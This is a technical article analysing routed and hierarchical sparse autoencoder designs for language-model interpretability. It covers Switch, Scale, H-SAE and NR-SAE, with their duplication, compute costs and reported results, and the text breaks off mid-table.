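Near-duplicates below the threshold could make the true amount of repetition larger. But to explain the whole gap, they would have to make about half of the dictionary redundant. This seems unlikely for the 16-expert SAE that Mudide and colleagues trained, because they found that its experts were distinct.

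The toy case with one latent per expert suggests that another part of the loss could come from experts leaving features out instead of copying them, which the count of duplicates does not include. If the router spreads a rare feature evenly over 16 experts, each expert may reduce its error more by using the latent for a more common feature. If only one expert learns the rare feature, the SAE has no duplicate of it but lacks a dedicated latent for it in 15 of every 16 activations where it occurs.

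Co-occurrence could therefore cause much of the loss even if the duplicates themselves do not. Training a dense TopK SAE with 22,118 latents, 10% fewer than the original baseline, would give a direct estimate of the loss due to duplicates. If its error were only slightly higher than the full-width SAE's, most of the gap would have to come from features that experts leave out, errors in the size of the output, or each copy learning from fewer examples.

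## Does activating several experts reduce the duplication?

A Switch SAE needs duplicate latents partly because only one expert can work on each activation. In November 2025, *Beyond Redundancy* introduced Scale SAE, which lets several experts work on the same activation and also changes how each encoder trains. Both reconstruction error and measured duplication fell in the paper's experiments, but removing duplicates probably explains little of the drop in error.

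### Several experts, one shared TopK

The router computes a probability for each expert, just as in a Switch SAE, but it selects the $e$ most probable experts instead of one. Each selected expert scores all its latents. TopK then runs once over all these scores together, so the experts compete for the same $k$ places and L0 stays at $k$. Each expert decodes its own surviving latents, and the SAE adds up the outputs, weighted by the router probabilities. If $T$ is the set of selected experts and $\mathbf{z}_i$ holds the surviving latents of expert $i$, the reconstruction is

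$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(\mathbf{x}) \, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i \mathbf{z}_i.$$

(The published equation leaves out the shared bias.) The load-balancing loss has the same form as before.

For example, suppose a router with $e = 2$ selects expert 1 with probability 0.5 and expert 2 with probability 0.3. The highest scores are 6 and 4 in expert 1 and 5 in expert 2. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps the 6 and the 5, which contribute 3.0 and 1.5 to the reconstruction after weighting. The rejected latent, with a score of 4, would have contributed 2.0. Because TopK ranks the raw scores, it can select a latent from a low-probability expert that then contributes very little. Training can correct for this on average by making some encoder rows longer than others, but not for each activation.

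### Which duplicates become unnecessary?

Suppose every activation contains exactly two of the features A, B and C, and all three pairs are equally common. A Switch SAE with one expert for each pair needs two latents per expert, or six latents for three features. A Scale SAE with $e = 2$ can give each feature its own expert and activate the two experts whose features are present, so it needs only three latents. Both designs score two latents per activation.

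Activating several experts also makes copies less useful. Two copies of a latent in different experts can be active together, which cannot happen in a Switch SAE, and the second copy then takes one of the $k$ places while adding nothing that the first could not. Training can reduce the error by turning the second copy into a different latent.

Duplication is harder to avoid for features that occur in nearly all text. When the load is equal, activating $e$ experts lowers the minimum number of copies from $\lceil qN \rceil$ to $\lceil qN/e \rceil$, where $q$ is again the fraction of activations that contain the feature. With 8 of 256 experts active, a feature present in every activation needs 32 copies, the same number as in a Switch SAE with 32 experts. However, Scale SAE can come closer to this minimum than a Switch SAE for many features at once. It could use one of its eight active experts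 for common features and choose the other seven for the rest of the activation, while a Switch SAE has to choose a single expert for the whole activation.

### The cost of more, smaller experts

*Beyond Redundancy* keeps the total width at 24,576 latents and uses smaller experts when more of them are active, so every layout in its main comparison scores 768 latents per activation.

| Design | Active experts | Latents per expert | Router weights | Active weights in total |
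|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense TopK, 768 latents | none | none | none | 1,179,648 |
| Switch SAE | 1 of 32 | 768 | 24,576 | 1,204,224 |
| Scale SAE | 2 of 64 | 384 | 49,152 | 1,228,800 |
| Scale SAE | 4 of 128 | 192 | 98,304 | 1,277,952 |
| Scale SAE | 8 of 256 | 96 | 196,608 | 1,376,256 |

The paper calls this a strict FLOP match, but it doesn't count the router. With 256 experts, the router adds about 17% to the experts' active weights, and the total is 14% higher than the Switch SAE's. If sparse kernels limit the decoder's work to 32 active latents, the difference in the forward pass grows to about 27%. A dense SAE with 24,576 latents still has 27 times as many active weights.

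The smaller experts may also run less efficiently on a GPU. With a batch of 8,192 activations and equal loads, each expert receives 256 activations in both the Switch SAE and the 8-of-256 Scale SAE. But the Scale SAE's expert matrices are an eighth of the size, so its encoders perform about 128 operations per number moved between memory and processor, compared with about 307 for the Switch SAE.

The shared TopK adds a further delay when the experts run on separate GPUs. In a Switch SAE, an expert can select and decode its latents without waiting for any other expert. In a Scale SAE, no expert can start decoding until the system has collected and ranked the scores from all the selected experts. *Beyond Redundancy* reports no wall-clock times, so the size of these delays is unknown.

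### Feature Scaling

The second part of the design, Feature Scaling, splits each expert's encoder matrix into two pieces. One is the average of its rows, $\overline{\mathbf{W}}_i$, repeated for every latent. The other, $\Delta\mathbf{W}_i$, holds each row's deviation from that average. The encoder then uses

$$\widehat{\mathbf{W}}_i = \overline{\mathbf{W}}_i + (1 + \omega)\,\Delta\mathbf{W}_i,$$

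where $\omega$ is a number that the SAE learns. The idea comes from image processing, where a high-pass filter strengthens fine detail. *Beyond Redundancy* calls the average row the low-frequency component and the deviations the high-frequency component, though no actual frequencies are involved.

For example, the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the average (1, 0). With $\omega = 0.5$, the encoder would use (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) instead. Their cosine similarity would fall from 0.92 to 0.83, which is below the threshold for counting duplicates.

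However, an ordinary encoder could learn (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) directly. For any $\omega$ other than −1, Feature Scaling can produce any encoder matrix if the stored weights have that matrix's deviations divided by $1 + \omega$. The set of possible encoders is therefore the same with or without the method, so any benefit has to come from how training finds the weights.

Feature Scaling does change training. With plain gradient descent, each step moves the rows' deviations from their average $(1 + \omega)^2$ times as far as it otherwise would, or 2.25 times as far when $\omega = 0.5$. The Adam optimiser largely evens out differences in gradient size, so with Adam the factor would be closer to 1.5. The average row moves at its usual speed, so training separates an expert's latents faster than it shifts them all in a common direction.

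An appendix to *Beyond Redundancy* supports the view that this is a matter of optimisation. It tests two other ways to split the encoder, subtracting either an identity matrix or a learned matrix instead of the average row. The learned matrix did about as well as the average row, but the identity matrix gave a much higher error. All three versions can represent any encoder, so the difference must come from where training starts or how it proceeds.

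#### A possible role in correcting the size of the output

In the experiments, $\omega$ always became positive, and it was larger when more experts were active. The researchers conclude that the SAE learns to strengthen fine detail. A simpler explanation may be that $\omega$ compensates for the router's weighting, which shrinks the latents. The probabilities of all the experts add up to 1, so the active experts' average probability is at most 1/8 when eight are active and 1/16 when 16 are. The more experts are active, the larger the latents have to be before they are weighted.

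Feature Scaling is a quick way to enlarge them. If an expert has 96 encoder rows of length 1 in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.10. The deviations from that average then hold about 99% of the squared length, so multiplying them by $1 + \omega$ enlarges almost the entire encoder. Rows in a trained expert are probably less varied, so the effect may be weaker. Multiplying the whole encoder by one learned number instead would help distinguish between the two explanations. If that worked equally well, the split into average and deviations would be unnecessary. Another useful control would be to divide the selected probabilities by their sum, which would remove part of the shrinkage.

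### Results at equal computation

On general web text, Scale SAE had a lower error than the Switch, TopK and Gated SAEs at every sparsity that *Beyond Redundancy* tested. The table below compares its reported advantage over the next-best baseline with a rough estimate of how much extra width alone would help a dense SAE. The estimate compares 24,576 latents with 768, using Gao and colleagues' formula for the part of the error that more latents can reduce.

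| L0 | Scale SAE's error compared with the next-best baseline | Estimated gain from 32 times the width |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.2% lower | 43% lower |
| 64 | 42.0% lower | 49% lower |
| 128 | 42.5% lower | 53% lower |

The Switch SAE did no better than the TopK SAE, so the next-best baseline must have been a dense SAE with 768 latents. That is one latent per activation dimension, far fewer than researchers normally use. Scale SAE stores 32 times as many, and its advantage is somewhat smaller than the formula predicts for that much extra width. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to GPT-4 and the total error also contains a part that width can't reduce. Still, they suggest that extra width could explain the whole advantage.

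This result is still useful, because Scale SAE gets the benefit of the wider dictionary while scoring only 768 latents. But it leaves open how much accuracy is lost by routing to several experts, because *Beyond Redundancy* did not train a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents for direct comparison. All the experiments also use one layer of one small model, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have repeated them on a larger one.

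On biomedical exam questions, Scale SAE had the lowest error in nearly all settings. Its loss recovered was close to the TopK SAE's, slightly lower with up to four active latents and higher with eight or more. Having 32 times as many latents therefore affected the reconstruction error more than it affected the language model's predictions, at least on text unlike the training data.

The researchers also measured how interpretable the latents are. For each latent, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly. They then had Llama-3, a language model from Meta, judge whether other passages fitted the same concept, and used its accuracy as the score. Scale SAE scored higher than all the baselines at every level of activation. The comparison with the dense SAEs again favours the wider dictionary, because each of their 768 latents has to cover a broad mixture of concepts. The comparison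 with the Switch SAE is better evidence about routing because it has the same width as Scale SAE, but this Switch SAE is also the one that reconstructed unexpectedly badly.

### Two experts or sixteen?

*Beyond Redundancy* varied the number of active experts, $e$, from 1 to 16 to isolate its effect. Runs with one active expert were unstable. Increasing $e$ to 2 gave most of the improvement, and runs with more active experts had similar errors.

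These runs probably used different amounts of computation. An appendix describes a related experiment with the same values of $e$ and 64 experts throughout. With 24,576 latents in total, each expert has 384, so the SAE scores 384 latents at $e = 1$, 768 at $e = 2$ and 6,144 at $e = 16$. If the main test used the same layout, moving from one expert to two also doubled the number of latents to choose from. The SAE with 16 active experts would also have scored eight times as many latents as the one with two, which makes it more striking that it did hardly any better.

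The strength of the balancing loss may have differed too. If its fractions $f_i$ count every expert that receives an activation, they add up to $e$ instead of 1, so the same $\alpha$ would make the loss twice as strong with two active experts as with one. An experiment that kept 768 scored latents and tuned $\alpha$ separately for each $e$ would give a fairer comparison.

With 16 active experts, the error rose sharply when only a few latents were active. At $k = 2$, at most two of the 16 experts can contribute. If the router spreads its probability evenly over the 16, it also scales each contribution by 1/16, so the latents have to be 16 times as large to compensate. Feature Scaling removed most of the problem, reducing the error by an average of 10.9% in this setting and improving loss recovered by 1.75%. This is consistent with Feature Scaling mainly correcting the size of the output. It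 also helped in nearly all the other settings, and at an L0 of 2 it improved loss recovered by an average of 4.1%.

### What happened to the duplicates?

The share of latents with a close match was much lower with two or more active experts than with one. Feature Scaling reduced it further in most settings, by over half at an L0 of 16. *Beyond Redundancy* does not specify whether it compares encoder rows or decoder columns. If it compares rows, Feature Scaling could lower the share by enlarging the differences between them, as in the example with two rows, while the decoder columns stayed as similar as before.

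With several active experts, duplication was lowest when few latents were active. Mudide and colleagues found the reverse in Switch SAEs, where duplication fell as the number of active latents (L0) increased. A TopK shared across the experts could explain the difference. When $k$ is small, a second copy of a latent takes up a large share of the $k$ places, so there is more pressure during training to remove it.

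In SAEs with several active experts, the remaining similarity is mostly between latents in the same expert. *Beyond Redundancy* treats high similarity between experts as redundancy and high similarity within an expert as a sign of coherence. But two latents that point in nearly the same direction take up two places in the dictionary even if they are in the same expert, and in that case routing doesn't make the second one necessary.

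Another measure, the average overlap between the active latents of different verbs, is hard to use as evidence for or against Feature Scaling, because the researchers interpret both decreases and increases as improvements. Feature Scaling reduced the overlap by an average of 6.2% in SAEs with several active experts, which they interpret as greater diversity. With one active expert it increased the overlap, which they interpret as less redundancy.

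#### Do the experts specialise?

The test with 1,500 past-tense verbs gives better evidence. With one active expert, the router spread these verbs widely, but with several, a small group of experts handled most of them. This concentration is unlikely to be a side effect of the larger $e$, because sending each verb to more experts should spread the verbs more widely. That effect explains at least part of the weaker concentration at $e = 16$, where every verb goes to 16 different experts even if they specialise perfectly.

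The test has no baseline for other words. If the router sent most text to the same few experts, past-tense verbs would also look concentrated. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes this kind of comparison in toy models with ten experts each, measuring how often the router uses an expert on arbitrary inputs and how often when the expert's own features are active. In nearly all cases, the router used the more specialised experts less often on arbitrary inputs but far more often when their features were active. Running a random sample of words through Scale SAE would allow the same check.

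A case study of the word "apples" shows that the experts specialised incompletely. The router selected eight experts, but four of the eight strongest latents came from expert 0. The researchers labelled these four plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. They acknowledge that this mixture of grammar and meaning falls short of their aim. Expert 61 added a latent for words ending in "s", and the strongest latent from expert 53 had no clear meaning.

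The case study also used more computation than the main comparison allowed. Expert 0 includes a latent numbered 288, but each expert would have only 96 latents if 8 of 256 experts were active. The layout was probably 8 of 64 experts with 384 latents each. That layout scores 3,072 latents per activation, four times the main comparison's limit.

#### The figures of 24% and 99%

The abstract of *Beyond Redundancy* reports 24% lower reconstruction error and a 99% reduction in redundancy compared with existing mixture-of-experts SAEs. The paper's text and appendices don't repeat either number or explain which settings the abstract compares.

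The 24% figure can't be for web text at an L0 of 32, 64 or 128, because Scale SAE's error there was at least 37% below the best baseline's, and therefore at least 37% below the Switch SAE's. The figure could be an average that includes lower L0 values, where the advantage was smaller, or it could come from the biomedical questions.

The 99% figure might come from comparing a single active expert with several. If 5% to 10% of latents had a close match at first, as in Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAEs, a 99% reduction would leave only about 12 to 25 such latents in the whole dictionary. The only reduction in duplicates that the text quantifies is the drop of over 50% from Feature Scaling. Until the researchers specify which settings they compared to get the 99%, the evidence supports a large reduction in duplicates but not a specific percentage.

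Removing a 10% share of duplicates would lower the error by only about 2% on the earlier estimate, so most of a 24% or 37% improvement probably has another source. One possible source is that the SAE can combine latents from different experts, which lets it use a rare feature that only one expert has learned. Another is that the single-expert baseline trained badly.

### Other remedies

An always-active expert would handle the common features that still need many copies in a Scale SAE. Language models already use this idea. According to the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), DeepSeekMoE has shared experts, which process every token, and routed experts, which process only the tokens sent to them.

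In the 8-of-256 layout, a Scale SAE could keep one expert permanently active and let the router choose the other seven, so it would still score 768 latents. If 96 features occurred in every activation and each had the minimum of 32 copies, storing them once in the shared expert would free 2,976 latents, or 12% of the dictionary. A feature present in a tenth of activations needs only four copies, so moving it to the shared expert would free fewer latents. The SAE would also have to score that feature's latent on every activation, although the feature is absent from nine tenths of them.

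A permanently active expert, expert-choice routing, or explicit deduplication might reduce the duplication, but as of October 2026 there appear to be no published results from SAEs trained with any of them.

In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the activations it handles from the batch. If each of 256 experts takes 256 activations from a batch of 8,192, every expert has the same load without a balancing loss, and each activation gets eight experts on average. This would remove the conflict that the loss creates between balanced loads and accurate routing. But each expert would process only 1/32 of the activations, so a feature present in every activation would still need 32 copies. Some activations might get no expert. The experts that process an activation would also depend on the rest of the batch, which is awkward for a researcher who wants the same token in the same text to activate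 the same latents every time.

A training penalty for similar decoder columns in different experts could reduce duplication directly. Comparing all pairs of 24,576 columns would take about 232 billion multiplications per step, 48 times as many as the encoders of a 32-expert Switch SAE need for a batch of 8,192. Sampling a small share of the pairs would reduce the computation enough to be practical. In a Switch SAE, though, the penalty could remove an expert's latent for a feature that its activations contain, and the SAE can't use another expert's latent at the same time. Merging duplicates after training can cause the same problem. Both methods suit a Scale SAE better, because the router can learn to activate the expert that keeps the feature alongside the one that loses it.

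## Can broad features decide which narrower ones are scored?

In a Switch SAE or a Scale SAE, the router is separate from the dictionary, and its directions need not match any recognisable feature. A dictionary could instead do its own routing, with broad latents determining which narrow ones the SAE then scores. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced an SAE of this kind, the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*.

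### First the dog, then the corgi

The design follows work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. In their account, a category such as "dog" has one direction that indicates whether a dog is present, and a separate low-dimensional space in which each breed is a point. The vector for "corgi" is the dog direction plus a second vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

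An H-SAE has a part for each of these. Its top level is an ordinary TopK SAE with $k$ active latents. Every top-level latent owns an expert, which is a small dictionary of sublatents, and the expert runs only when its latent is active. It projects the activation onto a few dimensions, scores its sublatents there, keeps the highest one and projects the result back. If $T$ is the set of active top-level latents, the reconstruction is

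$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in T} \left( z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{\Pi}^{\text{up}}_j \, \text{SAE}_j(\mathbf{\Pi}^{\text{down}}_j \mathbf{x}) \right).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of top-level latent $j$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its decoder column, and the two $\mathbf{\Pi}$ matrices project into the expert's subspace and back. $\text{SAE}_j$ is the small dictionary, with TopK set to 1. Muchane and colleagues left out biases because they found that subtracting a mean or adding a bias made training less stable.

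For example, suppose the activation for "corgi" is (3, 0.9, 1.2) and the dog latent has the direction (1, 0, 0). The latent's value is then 3. Its expert uses only the last two numbers, (0.9, 1.2), and has three sublatents.

| Sublatent | Direction in the subspace | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.5 | yes |
| Greyhound | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | no |
| Shih tzu | (0, −1) | −1.2 | no |

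The dog latent contributes (3, 0, 0) and the corgi sublatent contributes (0, 0.9, 1.2), so the reconstruction is exact. Without the expert, the squared error would be 2.25.

A dense SAE with $k = 1$ could also reconstruct this activation exactly, but only with a latent that points along the whole vector (3, 0.9, 1.2). The dog latent would then be inactive on corgis, which is feature absorption. In an H-SAE, the corgi sublatent can be active only when the dog latent is, so absorption can't occur between a latent and its own sublatents. One top-level latent can still absorb another.

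### How this differs from a Switch SAE

A Switch SAE uses one expert per activation, while an H-SAE uses $k$ (32 in the main experiments). In a sentence about a corgi in Paris, a single activation can therefore use both the dog expert and the city expert, so neither needs copies of the other's sublatents. Copies are still possible, because a sublatent for "Chicago" would be useful under both a latent for large cities and one for the American Midwest. Muchane and colleagues don't report how many sublatents are near-duplicates.

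The latents that open the experts also contribute directly to the reconstruction, through the term $z_j \mathbf{d}_j$. They therefore receive a gradient just as in an ordinary TopK SAE, and the H-SAE needs neither a router probability nor a load-balancing loss. However, the expert's output is not multiplied by $z_j$, so no gradient flows through that output to the encoder row that opened the expert. Training therefore optimizes the row for its own latent's contribution to the reconstruction, not for opening the expert when the expert would help.

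The training loss includes the error of the top level's reconstruction alone, weighted by 0.1, to keep the top level meaningful without its experts. Muchane and colleagues also penalise overlap between the encoder row of one top-level latent and the decoder column of another, to discourage redundant latents. They are unsure whether this penalty reduces redundancy, but it kept the share of dead latents well under 1%.

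### What do 262,144 sublatents cost?

The top level is still dense, and its encoder accounts for nearly all the computation. The counts below are for activations of 2,304 numbers, the size used in Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 top-level latents, 16 sublatents for each, subspaces of four dimensions and $k = 32$.

| Step | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|
| Score 16,384 top-level latents | 37,748,736 |
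| Project the activation into 32 subspaces | 294,912 |
| Score 512 sublatents | 2,048 |
| Decode 32 sublatents inside their subspaces | 128 |
| Project the results back | 294,912 |

The last four steps add 592,000 multiplications, or about 1.6% of the encoder's work, and give the SAE 262,144 more latents. Almost all of these multiplications are for projection, which takes $2ksd$ of them, the same as scoring $2ks = 256$ extra latents. The number of sublatents hardly affects the count, because the expert scores them on four numbers instead of 2,304. A dense SAE with the same total of 278,528 latents would take about 642 million multiplications to score them, nearly 17 times the H-SAE's full count.

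The low-dimensional subspaces also save memory, which routing alone does not. Sixteen ordinary latents need 73,728 encoder and decoder weights, but an expert with 16 sublatents needs only 18,560. The whole H-SAE has about 380 million weights, five times as many as its top level alone but less than a third of the 1.28 billion in a dense SAE of the same total width. However, the 16 sublatents of an expert have to share four dimensions and cannot detect anything outside them.

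Training costs more than the forward pass suggests. Muchane and colleagues argue that the memory for a training step grows only with the activated weights. But they train on batches of 32,512 activations, and 32,512 × 32 openings spread over 16,384 experts come to about 64 per expert. Unless the openings are very uneven, most experts therefore receive a gradient at every step. The overlap penalty is another cost. Multiplying every encoder row by every decoder column takes about 618 billion multiplications, half as many as the top-level encoder needs for the whole batch. (Rearranging the sum would bring this down to about 14%.)

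The H-SAE trained slightly faster than the TopK baseline in wall-clock time. Muchane and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's extra loss for dead latents, which used a lot of memory in their simple implementation. They did not try to optimize their code and give no detailed timings, so the result shows only that the hierarchy did not slow training much.

### Reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues ran their main experiments on one billion residual stream activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. About half of the tokens were English. They scaled every activation to length 1 and trained H-SAEs and TopK SAEs for four passes over the data. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as Gemma Scope, Google's published set of SAEs for the same model, so the baseline does not seem weak.

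With either 16 or 64 sublatents per expert, the H-SAE explained more variance and damaged the language model's predictions less than a TopK SAE with as many latents as the H-SAE has at its top level. The paper calls the effect dramatic but shows it only in plots, without giving numbers.

The paper's one specific claim about compute is that the H-SAE with 64 sublatents is "on par with the standard SAE with 32 top-level features", at a quarter of the compute. An SAE with only 32 latents would make no sense as a baseline, so "32" probably means 32k, or 32,768. The paper also describes H-SAEs with 8k top-level latents, and 8,192 is a quarter of 32,768. With 64 sublatents in subspaces of eight dimensions, such an H-SAE would need about 27% of the larger SAE's encoder multiplications, which fits the claim. On this reading, adding experts improves reconstruction about as much as making a dense dictionary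 four times as wide. It is unclear from this claim whether the two match on explained variance, the language model's loss or both.

### Twice as many active latents

The baseline uses 32 latents per activation, while the H-SAE uses 32 top-level latents and up to 32 sublatents. A higher L0 lowers the error in any SAE, so some of the gain would appear without a hierarchy.

Earlier results suggest that doubling the number of active latents reduces error roughly as much as quadrupling the dictionary's width. Going from $k = 32$ to $k = 64$ cut the unexplained variance by more than a fifth in Kurochkin and colleagues' TopK SAEs. Quadrupling the width at $k = 32$ lowers the reducible error by about 20%, according to Gao and colleagues' formula. These figures come from different language models, so their agreement may be partly luck. Still, the H-SAE apparently matched a dictionary four times as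 wide, and its extra active latents could account for all of that claimed parity.

Doubling a dense SAE's active latents from $k = 32$ to $k = 64$ adds only 73,728 multiplications for decoding, an eighth of what the experts add. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ would therefore have been the natural second baseline.

Counting a sublatent as a full latent is somewhat unfair to the H-SAE, though. Choosing one of 16 sublatents takes four bits, while choosing one of 16,384 latents takes 14. A researcher may also find "dog, specifically a corgi" easier to read than two unrelated latents. And in a small H-SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained on Gemma's unembedding matrix (the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens), most selected sublatents had values close to zero unless the finer distinction was relevant. The effective L0 on activations may therefore be well below 64, and reporting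 it would help show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares an H-SAE with a TopK SAE at equal L0, but on images. The H-SAE had 32 active top-level latents and 32 active sublatents, and the TopK SAE had $k = 64$. Their total widths were almost the same, at 6,137 and 6,144 latents respectively. The activations came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions; DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that reads both images and text.

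| Source of the activations | Unexplained variance, TopK | Unexplained variance, H-SAE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.0% | 11.5% | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 20.3% | 26.5% | 30% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 19.2% | 21.7% | 13% |

The H-SAE's advantage disappears when the number of active latents is held equal. However, the two SAEs had the same width in this comparison, and for CLIP and DINOv2 the H-SAE needed only about a quarter of the TopK SAE's multiplications. Switch SAEs make the same trade-off at equal width. Cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was higher for the TopK SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 but higher for the H-SAE on Gemma-4, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

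### Absorption and translated sentences

Muchane and colleagues tested for absorption with a task from *SAEBench* that measures how well a classifier can identify a word's first letter from an SAE's latents. One latent per letter should be enough. But if the latent for "starts with S" doesn't activate on some S words because more specific latents activate instead, the classifier needs several latents to identify the letter. The H-SAE showed less absorption than the TopK SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary got wider.

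This may be partly because the experts handle the fine detail, so top-level latents benefit less from specialising. But the number of active latents also matters, because an SAE that can activate both a general and a specific latent benefits less from merging them. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ might therefore also have shown less absorption.

The other test looked for separate latents that represent the same thing in different languages, such as one for a French full stop and another for an English one. The researchers took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate them into French, Spanish and German. They listed the eight most active latents on the last token of each version, then compared the lists for two languages and counted the latents that appeared in only one. The count runs from 0 for identical lists to 16 for lists with nothing in common. For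 English and French, it averaged 8.4 with the H-SAE and 9.8 with the TopK SAE.

Since each list has eight entries, the number of shared latents is half of what remains when the count is subtracted from 16.

| Languages | Shared latents of 8, H-SAE | Shared latents of 8, TopK |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
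| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

All six language pairs share more latents in the H-SAE, but the gain is always less than one latent in eight, and English and French still share fewer than half. The paper doesn't specify whether the lists include sublatents. If they contain only top-level latents, an H-SAE could move the differences between languages into its experts, where this test would miss them.

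### A variant with full-size experts

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts the H-SAE to find finer concepts inside image classifiers trained to recognise coarse ones, such as "contains fruit". Its version, HiSAE, drops the subspaces, so each expert takes the whole input. Each expert also keeps 16 sublatents instead of one.

HiSAE has 4,096 top-level latents with 512 sublatents each, or about 2.1 million sublatents, and it opens 32 experts. Scoring those experts' 32 × 512 sublatents on the full input takes four times as many multiplications as scoring the top level, so the experts are no longer a small addition to the computation. The SAE still scores only about 1% of its latents. It can also have 544 latents active at once, while the concept embeddings in these classifiers have only 16 numbers each, so accurate reconstruction would not be much evidence that the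 latents are meaningful.

Hill and colleagues therefore checked the concepts directly. They made synthetic pictures of kitchens in which some ingredients come in several variants, then trained a new classifier on the concepts that HiSAE had found. The classifier detected ingredients such as apples with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and variants such as red apples with 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. These averages include only the discovered concepts that matched a known one with a score above 0.7. Correcting the classifier's prediction for a discovered concept usually improved its final answer but sometimes made it worse. The study shows that a gated dictionary can find a second level of detail, at least in simple pictures. Hill and colleagues did not compare HiSAE with a dense SAE on reconstruction or compute.

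### Do the sublatents refine their parents?

Muchane and colleagues show convincing examples of the hierarchy. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, one for question words has sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who", and one for the Bay Area has one for Stanford. But they selected these examples, and they evaluated the hierarchy only by inspecting latents.

Grandien and colleagues measured this on the image models and found the opposite. They treat a latent as specific if the images that activate it resemble one another, and they count how often a sublatent is more specific than its parent. In the labelled categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, the subcategory is more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, compared with 50% for random scores. In the H-SAE, almost no sublatents were more specific than their parents, because the parents' images were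 fairly similar to one another while the sublatents' images were about as varied as random ones. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its sublatents had no clear connection to either.

A plain TopK SAE did much better on this measure, although it was trained without a hierarchy. The comparison somewhat favours the TopK SAE, because the researchers built its hierarchy after training from latents that tend to be active together. Those latents make up about a third of its dictionary, while the H-SAE's score includes all its sublatents.

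The H-SAE in this test also differed from the original in ways that could matter. It had only 361 top-level latents and activated 32 of them for every input, so each was active on about 9% of inputs on average, compared with 0.2% for a top level of 16,384. A latent active that often has to cover a broad mixture of inputs, which leaves its sublatents little to refine. Its subspaces had 16 dimensions for 16 sublatents, where Muchane and colleagues used four. On CLIP and DINOv2, its large batches also gave it about a tenth as many weight updates as the TopK SAE, even though it was trained on each image more times. The result is a strong reason for caution about small H-SAEs on images. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have run the same test on an H-SAE trained on text.

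There is some evidence for the same worry in text. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tree SAE* that a narrow latent can be active only when a broad one is without being related to it. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for politics appeared to be its child. Latents that are active on a large share of all tokens acquire unrelated children even more easily. An H-SAE guarantees that a sublatent's parent is active, but not that the two are related. It may be especially prone to giving weakly active parents unrelated children, because a parent that barely makes the top 32 opens its expert as fully as a strongly active one.

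As a remedy, Cao and colleagues propose requiring the parent's direction to also help reconstruct the child's concept. Their training loss adds the reconstruction error from the broad latents alone to the error from all the latents together. The H-SAE's loss has the same two parts, but gives the broad latents' error a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Raising that weight would be a simple way to test whether an H-SAE's sublatents can be tied more closely to their parents, and how much this would reduce reconstruction accuracy.

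## Can a language model's own router choose the dictionary?

A routed SAE normally has to learn how to divide its dictionary. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, so they already have a router that has learned to divide inputs among the experts. In October 2026, Bistras and Johnson released a preprint on NR-SAE, a design that uses the language model's router instead of training another.

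### A small dictionary for each expert

The NR-SAE experiments used layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. NR-SAE gives each of the 128 experts its own dictionary of 512 latents, called a bank. For example, when the language model runs expert 76, the latents in bank 76 become available. Training the banks does not change the router.

Each token therefore opens eight banks, and NR-SAE scores 4,096 of its 65,536 latents. It sets negative scores to zero and keeps the four highest in each open bank, so at most 32 latents are active. Scoring takes about 11.5 million multiplications per token, compared with 184.5 million for scoring every latent once. The routing requires no extra computation because the language model has to choose its experts anyway.

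NR-SAE does not reconstruct the residual stream. A mixture-of-experts layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a router weight and adds up the results. NR-SAE works on the outputs before this step, so each token provides eight separate vectors to reconstruct. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the output of expert $i$, its bank computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{D}_i \, \text{TopK}_4(\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{E}_i \mathbf{y} + \mathbf{b}_i)),$$

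where $\mathbf{E}_i$ and $\mathbf{D}_i$ are the bank's encoder and decoder. (The equation leaves out a mean that all the banks share.) The training loss multiplies each error by the expert's router weight before squaring it. An error in the output of an expert with a weight of 0.3 thus counts nine times as much as the same error at a weight of 0.1.

Bistras and Johnson also trained a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts a component's output from its input. It has the same banks, but each encoder receives the vector that enters the experts instead of the vector that leaves them. All eight open banks get the same input, and each predicts a different expert's output.

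### Three controls

NR-SAE could do well because it stores many latents, or because any way of dividing them into banks helps. To test these explanations, Bistras and Johnson trained three other layouts with the same loss and the same limit of 32 active latents.

| Layout | What selects the bank | Banks | Latents per bank | Latents scored per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
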